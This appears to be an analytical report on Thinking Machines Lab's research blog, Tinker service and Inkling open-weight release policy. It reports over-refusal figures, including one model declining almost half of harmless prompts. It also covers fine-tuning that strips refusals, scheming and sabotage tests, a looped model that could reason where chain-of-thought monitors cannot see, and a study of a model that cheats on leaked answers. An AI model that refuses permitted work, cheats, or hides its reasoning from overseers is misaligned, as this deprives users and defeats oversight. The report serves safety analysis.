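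Later researchers have found limits to on-policy distillation. Fu, Huang and colleagues showed that judging one token at a time is brittle on long tasks, and proposed a fix, according to the summary in *On Policy Distillation* (2026). Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the reverse KL penalty makes a student's answers less varied and gives unstable guidance where the teacher is unsure. The loss of variety could be a drawback for a company that wants AIs to differ from one another. But LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source AI software, used the method to teach a model its teacher's habit of shorter reasoning without hurting its performance.

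### Why identical prompts get different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Horace He and colleagues explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the first post on Thinking Machines Lab's blog, published in September 2025.

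Researchers at Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. He and colleagues showed that the usual programs for generating text with a language model add numbers in a fixed order. This ruled out, for text generation, a common theory that the differences arise because GPUs run many calculations at once and add the results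 in whatever order they finish.

The difference actually comes from other people's requests, which the server handles in the same batch. The batch grows and shrinks with demand. When it is small, the software splits each sum among several parts of the chip so that none sits idle. When it is large, each part computes whole sums. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which occasionally makes a different token rank highest, and the two answers diverge from there.

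The company's fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when a model processes 1,000 tokens of earlier text, the software always divides them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Outside developers soon reduced that slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on Thinking Machines' code and reported a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 62% in the original. The LMSYS developers also ran the same reinforcement learning job twice and got identical training curves.

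The fix does not cover every source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, showed that the number and version of GPUs can also change a model's answers. Small early differences can change the rest of a reasoning model's reasoning and its test score. The project's website, *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes another remedy, which stores the weights in a compact form but calculates with more digits.

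Safety researchers need repeatable answers when they compare models. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request before fine-tuning and complies afterwards. If answers vary with server traffic, a single comparison can't show that the fine-tuning caused the change. Repeatable answers also let outsiders check reported failures. A slightly different wording can still get a different answer, so repeatability doesn't make a model predictable in general.

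Reinforcement learning benefits too. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains on them usually round numbers differently, so the model learns from attempts made by a slightly different version of itself. This mismatch made performance collapse partway through one of the company's training runs. Making the two programs agree exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

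### The blog's publishing record

The remaining Connectionism post of 2025, Jeremy Bernstein's *Modular Manifolds*, is more exploratory. Bernstein proposed keeping a model's weight matrices within strict limits during training, so that none of them stretches or shrinks its input too much. His method beat AdamW, a standard training method, on a small image-recognition test, although each step took longer. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* later tested the idea on GPT-2, an early language model. Using different limits for different types of layer worked best, but some combinations made training fail.

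Thinking Machines Lab's *Connectionism*, the blog's index, still listed just four posts in June 2026:

- *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 10 September 2025
- *Modular Manifolds*, 26 September 2025
- *LoRA Without Regret*, 29 September 2025
- *On-Policy Distillation*, 27 October 2025

The company published four posts on the blog in under seven weeks, then none for at least seven months. This doesn't fit well with its plan to publish research often, though it released other work in that time, including Mantic's guest post and the preview of interaction models. The 2025 posts were unusually useful to outsiders, who could rerun the experiments and find their limits.

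By June 2026, Thinking Machines had retired two of the Tinker models it had used in its published on-policy distillation experiment. It updated its instructions to use newer models, so users can repeat the method on Tinker but not the exact original experiment.

### Misuse controls

During Tinker's private beta, the company reportedly vetted applicants and said it would add automated checks against misuse later. General availability removed the beta's limit on access. The introduction to Tinker's documentation does not mention any automated screening of customers' data or models. The company may run such checks without describing them, since details would help people evade them, but then outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

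Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated 15 July 2026, prohibits using the company's models to help create weapons capable of mass casualties, write malicious code, sexualize children, run scams or track people without authorization. It also prohibits removing a model's safeguards for any of these purposes. The policy covers the Inkling models, both on Tinker and after download, but not models from other developers, such as Qwen and Kimi.

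Customers who use those models on Tinker still have to accept Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last updated in January. According to Hall's *Tinker Terms Readiness Checklist*, the version in force at launch let customers own their datasets and the changes they made to a model, and made them responsible for using the results lawfully. It also allowed the company to access or remove their content to protect the service.

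Thinking Machines has a better chance of catching misuse on Tinker than with downloaded models, because the training data passes through its machines. A customer who uploads thousands of scam messages is fairly easy to spot. Reinforcement learning is harder to police because the customer can score the model's answers on their own computer and send back only the scores. The company can then see which answers did well, but not what the customer was looking for. Any check also has to work before the customer downloads the finished weights.

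## How the company decides whether to release a model's weights

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. The model accepts text, images and audio as input and produces text. It has 975 billion weights but uses about 41 billion for each token, because most of the weights are in groups called experts and the model uses only a few experts at a time.

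The company first trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then began post-training with example answers from other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines says these examples took a small fraction of the computing and reinforcement learning took most of it. The company used the examples even though it warned, in the same month, about models inheriting traits from the models that generate their training data.

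Inkling is less capable than the leading models, and the company did not claim otherwise. It presents Inkling as a good base for fine-tuning. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic fields, Inkling scored 29.7%, compared with 40.1% for GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Few people have the hardware to run the full version of Inkling. Each weight takes two bytes, so its 975 billion weights fill about 1.95 terabytes. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 2 terabytes of graphics memory, which means 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips or 8 of the newer B300s. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. These hardware requirements make misuse more expensive but don't prevent it, since anyone can rent the chips, and several hosting companies run Inkling for their customers.

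### The release policy

The company published its policy essay, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 16 days after it released Inkling's weights. By then it could no longer withdraw the model, because an independent mirror on Hugging Face had hosted a copy since at least 17 July.

Because a release is permanent, Thinking Machines Lab first asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. To judge safety, the company looks at what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can obtain the model, and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. It considers the world ready if organizations can patch their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI to strengthen their defences. The company says it has not worked out how to measure readiness.

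Its main example is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. A model like that helps defenders find holes and helps attackers exploit them. Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare, but every expansion of access also gives more people a chance to misuse them. The company's answer is to widen access in stages:

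- Defenders use the hosted model early, so that they can patch weaknesses before others find them.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it, for example into a filter that detects harmful requests.
- Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model.
- The weights become public if the evidence supports it.

These stages do not have to happen in a fixed order, and a model can stay at one indefinitely. Tinker provides the middle stages, since the company can monitor usage there and cut off users. Because the company also earns money from Tinker, it gives up less by withholding a model's weights than a developer with no hosted service would, which makes the policy easier to keep.

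### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Thinking Machines Lab suspects that a model's dangerous abilities come only partly from its general intelligence. Researchers often assume that these abilities arrive automatically as a model becomes more intelligent, which would mean that a developer could not release a highly capable open model without them. But much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and a model learns many of them from particular documents. A developer who removed those documents before training might get a model that reasons well but lacks the dangerous details.

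The company cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did worse on tests of that knowledge and about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. This matters for open weights because retraining usually removes refusals much more easily. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker who connects one to a search engine might recover much of what the filter removed.

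Thinking Machines Lab also warns that a very capable model might work out the facts that a filter removed by general reasoning, and that a filter may be unable to separate dangerous science from ordinary science. Hacking looks even harder to filter, because the skills that make a model good at finding bugs also make it good at ordinary programming.

It is unclear whether the company applied the idea to Inkling. In the model card, the company wrote only that its data processing "may include" filtering "to advance safety or other objectives".

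### How the company tested Inkling

The company's internal tests examined whether the model had dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) or hacking knowledge, and whether it could put that knowledge to use. They also covered ordinary misuse, including tasks where the model operates tools, and harmful prompts in 17 languages across text, images and audio.

Four outside organizations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's model spec, and Handshake AI examined conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. According to the company, none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond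 that of existing open-weight models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, so the company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and repeated the CBRN and hacking tests on them. These versions offered no help beyond what comparable open models already provide.

That experiment is more relevant to an open release than any measure of refusals, but as the company describes it, the training taught the models only to comply, not more about weapons or hacking. OpenAI's researchers did train a model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which the company cites. A determined attacker could do the same with Inkling.

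The company also gave no scores for its CBRN, hacking or loss-of-control tests in the essay or the model card, and did not name the models it used for comparison, so readers have to trust its summary.

It did publish scores on FORTRESS, a test of refusals. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 prompts designed to trick a model into helping with weapons, political violence or crime, each paired with a harmless one. For example, a request for instructions to make a chemical weapon is paired with a request for instructions to make aspirin. For each response to a harmful prompt, a panel of AI judges answers four to seven yes-or-no questions about how harmful the response is.

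Knight and colleagues measure harm, so lower scores are better in their paper. Thinking Machines reverses the scale, so 100% is the ideal score in both columns below. The figures come from Inkling's launch post and model card and from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Adversarial prompts handled safely, % | Harmless prompts answered, % |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 |
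| Inkling-Small, preview (15 July) | 75.6 | 94.1 |
| Inkling-Small, as released (30 July) | 71.6 | 96.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 54.1 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open weights) | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open weights) | 86.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4 | 98.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0 | 55.1 |

A model could score 100% on the adversarial prompts by refusing everything, so the two columns have to be read together. Claude Fable 5 was the hardest to trick, but it turned down almost half of the harmless requests. Inkling answered nearly all of those and still handled most adversarial prompts safely. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Inkling on both measures.

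At launch, the company said Inkling had the strongest safeguards of any open-weight model it had compared on FORTRESS. This was true among the five rivals it listed. Two weeks later, its comparison for Inkling-Small included MiniMax M2.7, which scored eight points higher on adversarial prompts but also refused harmless prompts more often.

Inkling-Small became somewhat easier to trick between its preview and its release. In July the company had said it was only finishing its tests before releasing the weights. But Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the preview was an earlier version, which the company then trained for two more weeks with reinforcement learning on coding. The extra training may have weakened the refusals, although a four-point drop on 500 prompts could be partly chance. The company does not appear to have said which version the outside testers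 used.

FORTRESS also has gaps, as it excludes hacking and uses only single-message prompts. Knight and colleagues left out hacking because they found it hard to grade objectively. The company says Inkling sometimes goes along with role-play and indirectly worded requests on harmful topics, a weakness close to what FORTRESS measures. It advises developers to add a separate filter such as Llama Guard, which checks a model's inputs and outputs. That works for a business protecting its customers, but a person who wants the harmful answer will leave the filter out.

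### The marginal-risk standard

The company concluded from these tests that releasing Inkling was unlikely to "add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". This is a marginal-risk standard, which measures only the danger a release adds, regardless of how much already exists.

A good argument for releasing Inkling's weights is that if an attacker can already download a model that is better at hacking, withholding Inkling protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. Besides Inkling's raw ability, the company considered whether its handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, might make existing dangers easier to exploit.

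But the standard permits the release of a quite dangerous model, as long as someone else has released a similar one first. A reckless release by a rival would therefore raise the level of harm that Thinking Machines Lab could call immaterial, even if its view of the danger had not changed.

The limit can also rise gradually. If each new open model is 5% better at some dangerous task than the best one before it, and every developer reasonably judges 5% to be immaterial, the ability doubles after 15 releases without anyone breaking the rule. A developer could prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of July 2026, or by setting an absolute limit that applies whatever its competitors do. The company has announced neither. It does say that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", and that its approach will have to change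 as its models get closer to that frontier.

### Inkling 2 Small and the promised date

The next model, Inkling 2 Small, was considerably closer. It is much better than its predecessor, Inkling-Small, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. The firm's *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), from November, gives the new model 31 and Inkling-Small 13 on version 5.0.1 of its overall index. Scores were higher in July, before the firm revised the index. *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gives Inkling-Small 40 and Inkling 41 on version 4.1.

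Artificial Analysis noted that Inkling 2 Small would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were public. The company reported that the model scored 25.4% on FrontierCode, a programming test, compared with 28.5% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 17.3% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. A large part of the case for releasing Inkling was that it was behind the best open models, and that argument is weaker for Inkling 2 Small because it is so close to them in coding.

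Inkling 2 Small was the first model Thinking Machines Lab launched after publishing its policy. On 5 November 2026 the company let Tinker customers use and fine-tune the model but did not release the weights. Customers could not download their fine-tuned versions either. The company said it intended to release the weights "next week after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming", and it has since done so.

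The tests could still matter even though the company announced a release date before the results were in. The company wrote that it intended to release the weights, which left it free to delay, and it may already have had some encouraging results. A serious finding, such as unexpected skill at designing weapons, would probably have stopped the release.

A borderline finding would have been much less likely to stop the release. Testers can discover a problem in a week, but that is rarely enough time to retrain a model and test it again, so in practice the company would have had to release the model anyway or miss a public date. Missing the date would have been awkward while the company was reportedly trying to raise $5 billion. It had handled Inkling-Small better in July, when it promised to release the weights once testing was complete, without setting a date.

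The order of events also only loosely matches the policy. Tinker customers could fine-tune the new model before outside testing had finished. A planned week of public access leaves little time to learn how people misuse a model, or for defenders to respond. The company had not said in advance which results would stop a release, so the release is poor evidence of how much the test results could have affected the decision.

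### Inkling 2 Mini and unwritten reasoning

On 20 November the company released a much smaller model, this time with open weights from the first day. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model has 26.4 billion weights, takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a laptop without an internet connection. A small model is less likely to have dangerous abilities, so skipping the stages is defensible. But it is also the easiest Inkling model to run privately, and the company's policy counts accessibility as a risk.

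The design of Inkling 2 Mini raises a different safety question. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and Inkling 2 Mini runs the middle layers three times, so it does more computation for each word it writes. Most current models write out their long reasoning in a chain of thought, which people or other programs can read for signs of deception. A model that repeats layers can do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

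The company measured the effect with a research version whose number of loops it could change. Without writing any reasoning, the model could manage tasks that would take a person 16 seconds when it used one pass, and 37 seconds when it used three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, performance kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as the model had trained with. As the loops increased, the model's written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and its results on sabotage tests showed no upward trend.

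The increase from 16 to 37 seconds is like making the model almost six times larger, based on research quoted in a forum post, *Tentative claim*. Across the 35 open-weight models in that research, doubling the time took 4.2 times as many weights. The post first suggested that enough looping would make reading a model's reasoning nearly useless as a safeguard. Its author later withdrew that framing and wrote that the worrying case would be the equivalent of about 100,000 times as many weights, of which looping could provide only a small part. An increase that large would raise 16 seconds to over an hour.

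So three loops do not appear to hide much. The sabotage result is weaker evidence, because a small model might be too poor at sabotage for extra loops to make a visible difference. It also doesn't show what would happen in a much larger looped model.

If written reasoning became less informative, researchers might try to read the model's internal activity instead. Fatima tested this in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, using a tiny looped model that could cheat because the answer sometimes leaked into its input. Simple detectors seemed to identify the cheating perfectly at every loop. But detectors given only the input did just as well, so the first detectors were probably picking up the leak and not anything about the model's reasoning. Thinking Machines released its research version publicly, which at least lets others look for better methods.

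### Documentation and promised follow-ups

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, liked Inkling's licence and thought the model competitive with Chinese open models. But he found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and the separate document on training data even shorter, "with almost nothing of interest in it". Two weeks later, the policy essay partly addressed his complaint about the model card by naming the outside testers and describing their work, but it did not address the one about the training data document.

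The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the company's public summary of Inkling's training data on 20 July. It gave the summary a C+ for both transparency (67.23%) and usefulness (70.77%). The summary followed the standard template but often gave only general information where the template encourages detail. Its section on data collected from websites scored only 39.76% for usefulness.

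As part of its safety case, the company argues that open weights let outsiders inspect the choices its staff made in training. But weights alone do not reveal which documents went into a model, so outsiders can't easily check whether the company filtered out dangerous material.

In the July essay, the company said it planned to publish a more detailed framework, with criteria for each stage of access and conditions that would stop a release. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. It still pointed readers to the July essay when it explained its plans for Inkling 2 Small in November. The company trained Inkling to follow a model spec, and Scale AI tested against it, but the company does not seem to have published it. Publishing specs was one of the examples it gave in its founding promises on safety.

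Thinking Machines announced the safety grants on 24 August. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits, which they can spend only on the company's own service. The suggested topics include better filters for hazardous training data, safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and models that help defenders more than attackers. The company also asks for ways to estimate marginal risk, which it had already based its decision to release Inkling on.
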